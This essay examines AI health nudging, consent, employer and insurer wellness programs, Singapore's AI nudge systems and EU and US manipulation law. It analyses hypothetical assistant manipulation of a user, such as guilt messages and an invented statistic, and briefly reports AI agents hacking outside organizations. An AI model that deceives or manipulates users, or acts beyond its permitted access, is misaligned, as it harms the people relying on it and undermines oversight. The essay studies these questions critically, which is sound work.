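Schmidt thinks that democratic control can meet such objections. Control requires more than consent, because a person can consent once and then lose all say. Besides elections, it requires that citizens can examine a nudge before and after it takes effect, and that courts, regulators and public interest groups can challenge it. Schmidt adopts Bovens's test of the watchful person for transparency, and compares nudges with car safety rules, which affect every buyer although few could describe them. Companies' nudges usually lack both transparency and democratic control, so Schmidt argues that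 public nudges and regulation could leave people less subject to the will of others.

This only partly answers Farrell. Schmidt notes that governments test nudges more rigorously than they test most policies, but a trial that measures only behavior would miss the resentment that Gerver and colleagues found among people who had refused to be nudged. Personalized nudges may also fail Bovens's test.

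Public approval matters most when some people pay for a benefit to others. An accountable public body has a better claim than a supplier acting alone to decide whether poorer Swiss households should pay more for cleaner electricity.

### Scope, withdrawal and renewal

Most defenders and critics of steering could accept it if Ruth chooses the goal, knows which methods the assistant will use, can find out when it uses them, and can end the steering without having to argue. Sunstein wants people to be free to refuse, Sugden accepts help for people who acknowledge a self-control problem, and Schmidt wants people to keep control after they first agree. Conly is an exception because she would let the law compel people to act in line with their own long-term goals.

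They could still disagree about how easy withdrawal should be. A person who wants to be bound wants withdrawal to be difficult at certain moments. Pettit's 24 hours' notice allows for this. Psychiatric agreements go further and may require doctors to treat a patient even while the patient is refusing treatment.

Withdrawal may also be incomplete. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) points out that once a developer has trained a model on someone's data, withdrawing consent doesn't remove the data's influence unless the developer retrains the model. Ruth can stop the messages, but if the company has trained its model on her responses, they may still affect how it steers other people.

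Asking Ruth to renew the arrangement periodically would check that the goal is still hers, but each request takes some of her attention, and her answer may depend on the time of day. If she doesn't reply, the arrangement can end, because she loses little by forgetting to renew it. That would be a bad rule for Save More Tomorrow, where people keep saving largely because they leave the plan alone, and where one overlooked email could cost an employee years of contributions.

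## When employers, insurers and governments commission the steering

So far Ruth's assistant has worked only for her. Suppose she also wants to exercise more, and her employer offers to pay for an assistant that will help. The employer is then the commissioning party, meaning someone other than the person steered who orders or pays for the steering. It hopes more exercise will lead to lower medical bills and fewer sick days. A health insurer would hope for smaller claims, and a government for a healthier population that costs less to treat.

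On most days Ruth and her employer want the same thing. Their interests diverge if she hurts her knee and needs rest, or decides she would rather spend her evenings at choir than at the gym. They may also diverge over her data, because an employer or insurer can profit from knowing who is likely to need expensive care, even if nobody gets healthier.

Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop where 30 experts discussed such conflicts. In one of their examples, an AI agent tells someone to stand up. The message may serve her interests if her vital signs suggest a health risk, but they think it may be exploitative manipulation if the agent sends it mainly to satisfy an insurer's requirement.

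The same words could be manipulative in only one of these cases, even though most definitions of manipulation don't mention who benefits. That judgment is easiest to defend if the agent hides its reason. People assume that a health assistant's advice is about their health, so the insurer's version misleads her. A message reading "Stand for two minutes to earn today's insurance credit" would correct that and let her decide whether the credit was worth it. The insurer would still choose what earned credit, and might choose whatever was easiest to measure.

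### What employers get for their money

Employers have paid for this kind of help for decades through wellness programs, which typically combine health checks with classes and rewards. Two large American trials tested these programs. Jones, Molitor and Reif ran one at the University of Illinois and reported it in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (2020). Zirui Song and Katherine Baicker ran the other at BJ's, a warehouse retailer, and published the first results in *Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes* (2019).

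| | University of Illinois | BJ's |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 3,300 employees to the program, 1,534 to a control group | 20 worksites to the program, 140 to a control group; 32,974 employees in all |
| Program | Health screening, questionnaire and activities, with cash rewards and paid time off | Eight modules on food, exercise, stress and similar topics, led by dietitians |
| Significant gains | More employees had ever had a health screening | More employees said they exercised regularly (70% against 62%) and managed their weight (69% against 55%) |
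| No significant effect | Medical spending, sick leave, gym visits, self-reported health | Blood pressure, cholesterol, body mass index, medical spending, absenteeism |
| Period covered | Up to 30 months | 18 months |

The results at BJ's had hardly changed after three years. BenefitsPRO's *wellness program study shows mixed findings after three years* (2021) reports that employees still described healthier habits, but neither their measured health nor their medical spending had improved significantly. J-PAL's *Workplace Wellness Programs to Improve Employee Health Behaviors in the United States* suggests that running the program for whole worksites may have changed workplace culture. Employees who had heard about exercise for months may also have learned which answers sounded good. Fewer than half of them took part in the surveys and screenings.

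The Illinois trial helps explain why earlier studies had been so encouraging. In the year before the program began, the employees who went on to participate had spent an average of $1,384 less on medical care than those who didn't. A researcher who compared the two groups afterward would have credited the program with a difference that already existed. Jones and colleagues made that comparison with their own data and found savings like those in earlier studies, but their randomized comparison showed none. NBER's *Assessing an Illinois Workplace Wellness Program* (2018) reports monthly health spending of $566 per person in the program group and $562 in the control group.

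An employer could still profit by attracting and keeping the kind of people who join its program. At Illinois, replacing one nonparticipant in every hundred employees with a participant would cut medical spending by about $14 per employee a year, without making anyone healthier. Jones and colleagues calculate that raising participants' share of the workforce by 4.3 percentage points would pay for the program. They found no significant effect on who stayed at the university over 30 months, so the program doesn't seem to have changed the workforce in this way. But an employee who wants help with her health has reason to worry if her employer could gain more by replacing her than by helping her.

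Neither trial tested an AI coach. Employees at the BJ's program sites completed an average of only 1.3 modules. An AI assistant on their phones could offer help far more often, which might make a program more effective but would also give whoever ran it much more information about each employee.

### The standing desks

Management and the labor union had approved the experiment in the Belgian office where researchers raised the desks every night. The 149 employees knew cameras would record them for a study of workplace behavior, but the researchers withheld the study's real purpose. When the desks first went up without explanation, some employees suspected the cleaners were protesting about full trash cans, and others blamed the marketing department. Celis and colleagues report that employees also filed three formal complaints of workplace bullying.

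The union's approval gave employees some protection, but it couldn't show which of them would mind. The researchers made people unrecognizable in the footage and promised to destroy it. Nobody had an assigned seat, so the researchers couldn't link standing to particular employees.

Celis and colleagues also tested a coaching session in which employees planned when they would stand and with which colleague. The session had no significant effect by itself. When the researchers combined it with raised desks and an explanation, employees stood 18.8 percent of the time, compared with 11.25 percent without the session. Over an eight-hour day, 18.8 percent is about 90 minutes, up from about nine minutes before the experiment. A week after the researchers stopped raising the desks, standing time had fallen to about 51 minutes. The researchers assigned whole departments to each treatment, and there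 were only eight departments, so differences between them may explain some of the gap between treatments.

Celis and colleagues think the raised desks helped partly because nobody had to be the only person standing. But the same social pressure could make it harder to refuse. When most of a department is standing, an employee with a bad back may have to lower her desk in front of everyone, and perhaps explain why.

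### When a reward becomes a price

Some insurers reward healthy behavior directly. Members of Vitality, a program started by the South African insurer Discovery, earn points toward discounts and other rewards for activities such as exercise recorded by a phone or watch. Because members choose how much to take part, comparing the claims of active members with everyone else's would introduce the same selection bias that Jones and colleagues exposed.

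A reminder to walk is a nudge, but a discount for walking isn't, because it changes what people pay. A financial incentive can be more respectful than a nudge, because people can see it and decide whether it is worth the effort. But a large enough incentive makes refusal expensive, even if it is called a reward.

Suppose an employer has 100 employees whose health insurance costs $4,000 each, or $400,000 in total, and they pay the whole cost themselves. It offers $1,000 off to anyone who meets a step target, and half of them do. If the program doesn't reduce medical spending, the standard price has to rise to $4,500 to cover the same bills:

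50 × $3,500 + 50 × $4,500 = $400,000

Employees who meet the target save $500, and those who miss it pay $500 more than they would without the program. To give the discount without raising anyone's price, the program would have to save $500 per employee, but neither trial found significant savings.

At Illinois, employees who didn't participate were more likely to be in the lowest-paid quarter of staff and had higher medical spending. A discount like this one could therefore shift money from poorer and sicker employees to healthier ones. That didn't happen in the Illinois trial because outside funders paid for the rewards.

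American employers may offer health incentives worth up to 30 percent of the cost of coverage, or 50 percent for programs to stop smoking. At the average family premium in 2017, 30 percent came to about $5,600. But Jones and colleagues cite an estimate that only 4 percent of large firms offered incentives above $1,000 a year.

### Singapore's AI nudges

Singapore's government uses AI nudges on a large scale. In *NudgeRank*, Chiam, Lim and Teredesai (2024) describe a system that their company, CueZen, built with the country's Health Promotion Board. It began with selected users of the board's Healthy 365 app in 2022, and since July 2023 it has generated daily messages for more than 1.1 million people. The board renewed the contract in March 2026. By then the system had delivered more than 400 million personalized "interventions", according to a company announcement in BioPharma Boardroom's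 *Singapore Health Promotion Board Renews Collaboration with CueZen* (2026).

Program managers write the messages and decide who is eligible for each one, such as people over 60 who walked fewer than 5,000 steps in the previous week. The software links users and messages in a network, using more than 130 markers such as age, weight and recent activity, along with each user's past responses. It then predicts which messages a user is most likely to open or rate. It sends each user at most one message a day, and about 30 percent of the time it picks an eligible message at random instead, to keep learning what the user likes.

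The system described by Chiam and colleagues learns which messages people open, so it may miss a dull one that would get them walking. Chiam and colleagues reasoned that people have to read a message before it can influence them. As a future improvement, they propose recommending the best next step toward a user's stated health goals.

The 12-week test compared 84,764 randomly selected users who got the messages with a similar number of matched users who got none.

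| | No messages | Daily messages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per day | 2,909 | 3,088 | 6.2% |
| Minutes of moderate or vigorous exercise per week | 47.0 | 50.6 | 7.6% |

The extra 180 steps take about two minutes to walk. Some may not reflect extra walking, since the messages could also have led people to wear or sync their trackers more often. The control group got no messages, so the test can't show whether messages selected by AI worked better than sending everyone the same reminder. A government needs to know that before it pays for personalization.

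Users opened 13.1 percent of the messages and rated 11.7 percent of those useful, or about 1.5 percent of all messages sent. Chiam and colleagues also report that people who opened three or more messages walked much more than those who opened none. As with the Illinois volunteers, the people who opened more messages may have been more active to begin with.

A newer Singaporean tool works from goals that people have discussed with a doctor. Under Healthier SG, the national preventive care program, residents aged 40 and over can make a free health plan with a doctor of their choice. On July 27, 2026, the government began a six-month trial of Health Plan AI, which turns the exercise goals in that plan into a weekly schedule. Synapxe's *Personalised exercise plans on Healthier SG for 270,000 users through AI* (2026) says the trial is open to an estimated 270,000 people aged 40 to 64 without chronic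 conditions.

According to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI工具助27万健康SG参与者 定制运动方案* (2026), users enter details such as their weight, how often they want to exercise, and what they like doing. The tool suggests activities for each day and links to community classes. When a reporter mentioned a sore shoulder, it refused to produce a plan and advised seeing a doctor. The tool is more like a boost than like Healthy 365's messages, because people ask for the plan and can learn from it how to arrange a week of exercise.

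Synapxe, the national health technology agency that helped build Health Plan AI, will evaluate it with the Ministry of Health before they decide whether to keep it. Healthier SG's *Why is Health Plan AI being introduced only as a beta feature* says the trial is meant to understand "user behaviour and receptivity". Earlier evidence was also mainly about acceptance. In *Personalised health plan development using agentic AI* (2026), 20 residents and seven clinicians gave favorable ratings to an AI assistant that drafted health plans. To find out whether Health Plan AI helps people reach their goals, the government would need to compare its users with similar people who have a health plan but no AI. An outside evaluator would also have less reason than Synapxe to favor the tool.

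### Consent when refusal has a price

Chiam and colleagues say that all Healthy 365 users had agreed to let the system use their data for personalized messages. How freely a person agrees depends on what happens if she refuses. An offer gives her another option and leaves her as she was if she turns it down. If whoever commissioned the program makes her worse off for refusing than she would have been without it, they are pressuring her.

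Singapore's check-in reward looks like an offer. The Ministry of Health's *One-Time 1,500 Healthier SG Healthpoints Benefit to Encourage Regular Health Plan Check-Ins* (2026) promises points worth 10 Singapore dollars to people who attend a check-in with their doctor and then view their updated plan. They can exchange the points for public transport, food and grocery vouchers (Yasmine, *Healthier SG*, 2026). Someone who skips the check-in loses only the voucher. The $1,000 discount in the insurance example puts pressure on employees because it raises the price for anyone who refuses. An employee can also feel pressure without any money involved, if she thinks her manager will notice who turned down the free coach.

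The points go into the same Healthy 365 app that sends the AI messages. Consent to the messages would mean more if people could turn them off and still collect their points.

Refusing a suggestion can also reveal information. Jenkins and colleagues point out that when someone declines an agent's suggestion to go for a run, the agent may learn something about her physical condition. If Ruth turned down every run for a month, an employer that saw the record might guess that she was ill or pregnant.

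People are likely to be more honest with an assistant if they know who will see their answers. Healthier SG's *Will the exercise plans generated by Health Plan AI be shared* says that during the trial, doctors don't see the plans unless users choose to show them. Marsfeldt and colleagues studied a chatbot for stroke survivors that also collects questionnaires the hospital uses to monitor patients. The hospital may need that information to treat them, but a patient who has skipped her exercises may not want to admit it.

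Healthy 365's messages also raise a disclosure problem. Chiam and colleagues write that nudges must be "perceived to be coming from a human expert" to be effective. People write the messages, but software chooses which one each user gets. A user who thought a health worker had looked at her week and decided to write to her would be mistaken, and might give the message too much weight.

### When the goal changes and the program doesn't

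One of Chiam and colleagues' sample messages congratulates a user on her daily average and says she is getting close to "your goal of 10,000 steps per day". The software fills in her average, but the 10,000 is a fixed part of the message, so a user could be told that this is her goal when she never chose it.

The system updates its profile of the user's behavior every day. If she stops walking, it may move her into a group of inactive users and send different encouragement, although she may have taken up swimming or given up the goal. She can rate a message as not useful, but the system can send it again after seven days. A user who no longer wants the goal needs a way to say so, because rejecting individual messages shows only that she dislikes those messages.

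Healthier SG has a yearly check-in at which a doctor can revise participants' goals. Of the participants due for one in 2025, 66 percent completed it that year. Health Plan AI could ask the others whether their goals still suit them before it makes another schedule.

A goal tied to an insurance discount is harder to change. If Ruth gives up her 10,000-step goal in March but her discount depends on it until December, she has to keep walking or lose the money. Jenkins and colleagues warn that a withdrawal may not reach every agent or company that already has the person's data. Whoever commissioned the steering could reduce these problems by letting Ruth switch goals during the year without losing her discount, and by requiring contractors to stop when she withdraws.

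### Why let someone else pay

The best reason to accept these arrangements is that many people would otherwise get no help. Someone with present bias might be glad of a coach but never pay for one, and others can't afford one. Unlike an app, an employer can also give staff paid time off to take part, as the Illinois program did.

A government can also justify paying for effects too small to be worth a subscription to any one person. Few people would pay for two more minutes of walking a day, but a health service that can reach a million people cheaply might reasonably do so. A government also has more reason than most employers to consider long-term savings. If Ruth changes jobs after three years, her old employer gets none of the later savings from her better health, while a national health system may still be paying for her care when she is 80.

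Defenders could add that whoever pays has a reason to find out whether the help works. The history of wellness programs is discouraging. By the time of the Illinois trial they had become an $8 billion industry, largely because of studies that compared volunteers with everyone else. Employers may still have got something for their money if the programs helped them recruit or keep staff.

An employer can help Ruth without controlling how her assistant steers her. It could pay a fixed fee and let her choose the assistant and the goal. To check whether the money was well spent, it could offer the benefit to a random half of its worksites first and compare average sick leave between the two halves, without seeing how far she walks.

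## What law and AI developers' rules allow

Nothing described so far requires employers or anyone else to keep an assistant's methods honest. The European Union sets the strictest legal limits in its AI Act, which bans some kinds of manipulation. AI developers have also published rules for how their models may influence people.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act applies to companies that supply AI systems and those that use them professionally. A system on the EU market or in use there breaks the ban if it uses a banned technique that materially distorts people's behavior, and the distortion causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025) explains each element. The guidelines aren't binding, and *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial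 intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The banned techniques are subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive. A subliminal technique influences people without their awareness, for example by flashing an image too briefly for them to notice. The Commission also counts misdirection as subliminal, where drawing attention to one thing makes people miss another. A purposefully manipulative technique undermines free choice, typically by exploiting biases or moments when a person is easy to influence. It can break the ban even if the person knows what is happening, as long as they can't resist it. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information.

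The word "purposefully" doesn't mean that someone has to intend the manipulation. The guidelines also cover a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training. Engineers who asked only for fewer late orders therefore couldn't excuse Ruth's guilt message by saying that the system had found it by itself. They would have a better defense if the manipulation was incidental and they had taken suitable precautions against serious harm.

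Material distortion means that the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Regulators normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would react, an approach the Commission borrows from consumer law. When the manipulation is personalized, they may consider a particular individual instead. That could matter for Ruth, because a message about diabetes might affect her but not the average user. But a trial showing that a message changed her behavior wouldn't be enough to prove material distortion, because a good argument can also change behavior.

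The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether it is significant depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort usually don't count, though small effects can add up.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion of behavior and significant harm, but not an impaired ability to make an informed decision, because people in these groups may already find informed decisions harder. The European Commission gives the example of an algorithm that advertises predatory loans to people in poor neighborhoods. Heavy debt can count as a vulnerability, so this ban might protect the indebted car buyer from a seller who exploited her debts. It doesn't cover loneliness, because anyone may experience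 it, and probably doesn't cover being tired at 11:20 for the same reason.

### How the guidelines treat helpful steering

The Commission's guidelines describe a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to quit smoking. The Commission considers it outside the ban because any discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. It adds that the chatbot makes no hidden attempt to influence decisions "beyond promoting healthy habits". But a subliminal message is hidden by definition, so this assurance applies only to the chatbot's aim, not to its method.

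Another example is an app that uses subliminal techniques to teach a foreign language. If the app is open about this and its users freely agree, the Commission doesn't regard it as manipulative at all. The smoking example doesn't mention consent, so a developer could read the guidelines as allowing covert steering toward health without permission if it is unlikely to do serious harm.

A dangerous system can be banned even if its aim is good. In a third example, a wellness chatbot is meant to support a healthy lifestyle but exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes some of them to exercise without rest or water. The chatbot breaks the ban if its provider hasn't taken suitable precautions, even though nobody intended the harm.

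Marsfeldt and colleagues present all six of their stroke chatbot's manipulative messages as leading to exclusion under the AI Act, which seems too strict given the harm requirement. A promise that medication will prevent another stroke could lead a patient to ignore symptoms and come to serious harm. But telling her to do her exercises without saying why is very unlikely to cause significant harm, so by the Commission's reasoning it would be legal.

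### Amendments and enforcement in 2026

The manipulation bans took effect in February 2025, but the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's bans only on August 2, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). National authorities share enforcement, and some were slow to prepare. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list included only eight of 27 national contact points in March.

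In June, the European Parliament approved amendments to the Act by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The amendments postponed some of the Act's other obligations and banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. That ban took effect in December. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists it ninth among the Act's bans, and both manipulation bans are among the first eight.

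Companies that break any of these bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. People can also complain to the authorities or go to court, according to EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps comes into force* (2026). But the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules concerned AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that had hacked outside organizations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), so it won't settle how much guilt an assistant may use to influence people.

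### Deceptive interfaces and feeds without profiling

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban has no threshold of significant harm. Under the AI Act guidelines, such "dark patterns" are manipulative or deceptive techniques that may also break the AI Act if they are likely to cause significant harm.

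Article 25 has two large gaps. It covers only platforms that distribute information to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces, so it might apply to Ruth's delivery app but probably not to a private conversation with her assistant. It also excludes practices already covered by the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or data protection law. The directive bans misleading and aggressive commercial practices, again without requiring significant harm. An assistant company that invents a statistic could therefore break consumer law while complying with the AI Act.

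In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for several breaches of the Digital Services Act. It found that X had breached Article 25 by selling blue "verified" checkmarks without meaningfully checking who was behind the accounts.

The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to explain the main factors that determine their recommendations. Under Article 38, the largest platforms must offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, which at least lets people avoid recommendations based on their weaknesses. In October 2025 a Dutch court issued a preliminary order requiring Meta to make this option easy to reach and to stop switching users back to the profiled feed.

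The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with problems that existing consumer law handles poorly. Its 2024 review of that law identified dark patterns, addictive design and personalization that exploits people's vulnerabilities, and estimated that online harms cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. The Commission consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a formal proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text before the act could take effect.

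### American rules

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 5. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which covers AI. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The invented statistic would be easier to challenge as deceptive than as unfair, because the FTC wouldn't have to show that it caused Ruth substantial injury.

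The FTC has used its powers against manipulative interfaces. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle charges that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without their consent and made it hard to cancel. The case also relied on a federal law about online subscriptions, which wouldn't apply to an assistant that sells nothing.

State laws fill a few of the gaps. California's privacy law doesn't recognize consent to the use of personal data if a company obtained it through a dark pattern, which the law defines by its effect on a person's autonomy or choice. Another California law, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to have safeguards against encouraging suicide and to remind known minors every three hours to take a break. Texas's AI law, which took effect at the same time, forbids AI systems that intentionally aim to get people to harm themselves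 or others or to commit crimes. Unlike the EU's ban, this ban requires intent, so it wouldn't cover a system that learned a harmful tactic by accident.

### What AI developers ask of their models

Anthropic trains its Claude models using a constitution, published in January 2026, that describes how the company wants them to behave. The constitution says Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it shouldn't exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's reasoning. The constitution treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be "comfortable disclosing".

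Most of this resembles Noggle's account of manipulation, in which emotions should suit the situation. The warning sign resembles Rawls's publicity principle, and a sincere manipulator could also pass it. But the constitution doesn't rely on disclosure alone. Under its rules, a good outcome doesn't excuse a lie, and Claude isn't supposed to tell even white lies that many people consider harmless.

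The versions of OpenAI's Model Spec published in 2025 forbid the assistant from steering users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own", whether by psychological manipulation, by hiding relevant facts or by emphasizing some viewpoints over others. This rule clearly covers an assistant that secretly promotes its maker's products. It less clearly covers one that exaggerates a health risk to help Ruth reach her own goal, though OpenAI's separate honesty rules should still stop it from inventing a statistic.

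Both companies want their models to consider users' long-term interests. Anthropic warns against both encouraging compulsive use and being paternalistic, and it accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. This test is close to Sunstein's "as judged by themselves", and Sugden's objection about unstable judgments applies to it too. OpenAI says that if a conversation seems to be heading away from the user's broader goals, the assistant should briefly point this out, then respect the user's decision.

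Neither document protects Ruth as a law would. A company can change its rules, and a model may fail to follow them. The rules also guide only what the model does, so they wouldn't stop a delivery company from using ordinary software to rearrange a menu.

### The five cases under two sets of rules

The table shows how the AI Act and Anthropic's constitution would apply to Ruth's five cases, assuming she is a healthy adult and the assistant runs on Claude. No regulator or court has ruled on cases like these, so the verdicts are inferences from the two texts.

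| Case | AI Act | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Requested reminder | Passes. It is open, and she chose it | Passes |
| Reordered menu | Passes. It may be misdirection, but significant harm is unlikely | Left open. Claude could easily disclose it, but it relies on her inattention |
| Guilt message | Probably passes, unless repeated messages are likely to cause serious distress | Fails, because it exploits the moment when she is weakest |
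| Invented statistic | Passes. It is deceptive, but significant harm is unlikely | Fails, because it is a lie |
| Long argument | Passes. The facts are accurate, and significant harm is unlikely | Left open. The arguments are legitimate, but the persistence may be paternalistic |

The AI Act probably allows all five, mostly because the worst likely result is that Ruth misses a meal she wanted. If she had diabetes and took insulin, going without food late at night could cause dangerously low blood sugar. The guilt message and the invented statistic might then break the ban, especially if the provider knew about her condition and had taken no precautions.

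It is less clear whether Anthropic's constitution allows the guilt message if Ruth asked for it in January. Anthropic lets users change some of Claude's normal behavior, for example by asking for harsh feedback, and her father's illness may well be relevant to her health. The long argument is harder to justify under OpenAI's Model Spec. Ruth has said she wants noodles, so the assistant should mention her goal once and then let her order.

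### Whether to ban harm or concealment

The AI Act allows covert steering that helps people or does them little harm. Lawmakers could close this gap by banning covert influence whatever its effects.

Keeping the harm threshold has practical advantages. A ban on all influence that people don't notice could cover the placement of fruit in the cafeteria, a savings plan with automatic enrollment, and a search engine that lists the most relevant result first. Cautious companies facing fines of up to 7 percent of turnover might abandon useful defaults or show users too many notices. The European Commission thinks the bans should be read narrowly because the penalties are so severe. A harm threshold also helps regulators focus their limited time on chatbots that encourage suicide or take people's savings.

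Renzo and others defend the view that manipulation can wrong a person even when it benefits her, which is the starting point of the case for a wider ban. Banning only harmful manipulation also lets the steerer judce what counts as a benefit. The Commission's smoking chatbot looks harmless because almost everyone agrees that quitting is good, but a developer could also claim that it is good for users to eat less, work more or spend less time with a difficult friend. The people being steered are best placed to disagree, but if the steering is covert, they won't know to object. Regulators will also struggle to prove harm when each person receives different messages and loses only a little.

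Lawmakers could avoid some of the problems of both rules by setting different duties for different kinds of influence. They could keep the AI Act's large fines for manipulation that causes serious harm, and treat deception as consumer law already does, without a high harm threshold. For personalized steering, they could require a company to state its aim and methods in advance, keep a record that users can inspect, and let users switch the steering off. A cafeteria layout or an ordinary default wouldn't need a notice, because it treats everyone alike and anyone can examine it.

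Under such a rule, the delivery app could still put Ruth's soup first if it told her why. The smoking chatbot could still use subliminal messages, but only with people who had agreed to them. Some smokers would miss out on messages that would have helped them, because they refused or never read the request.
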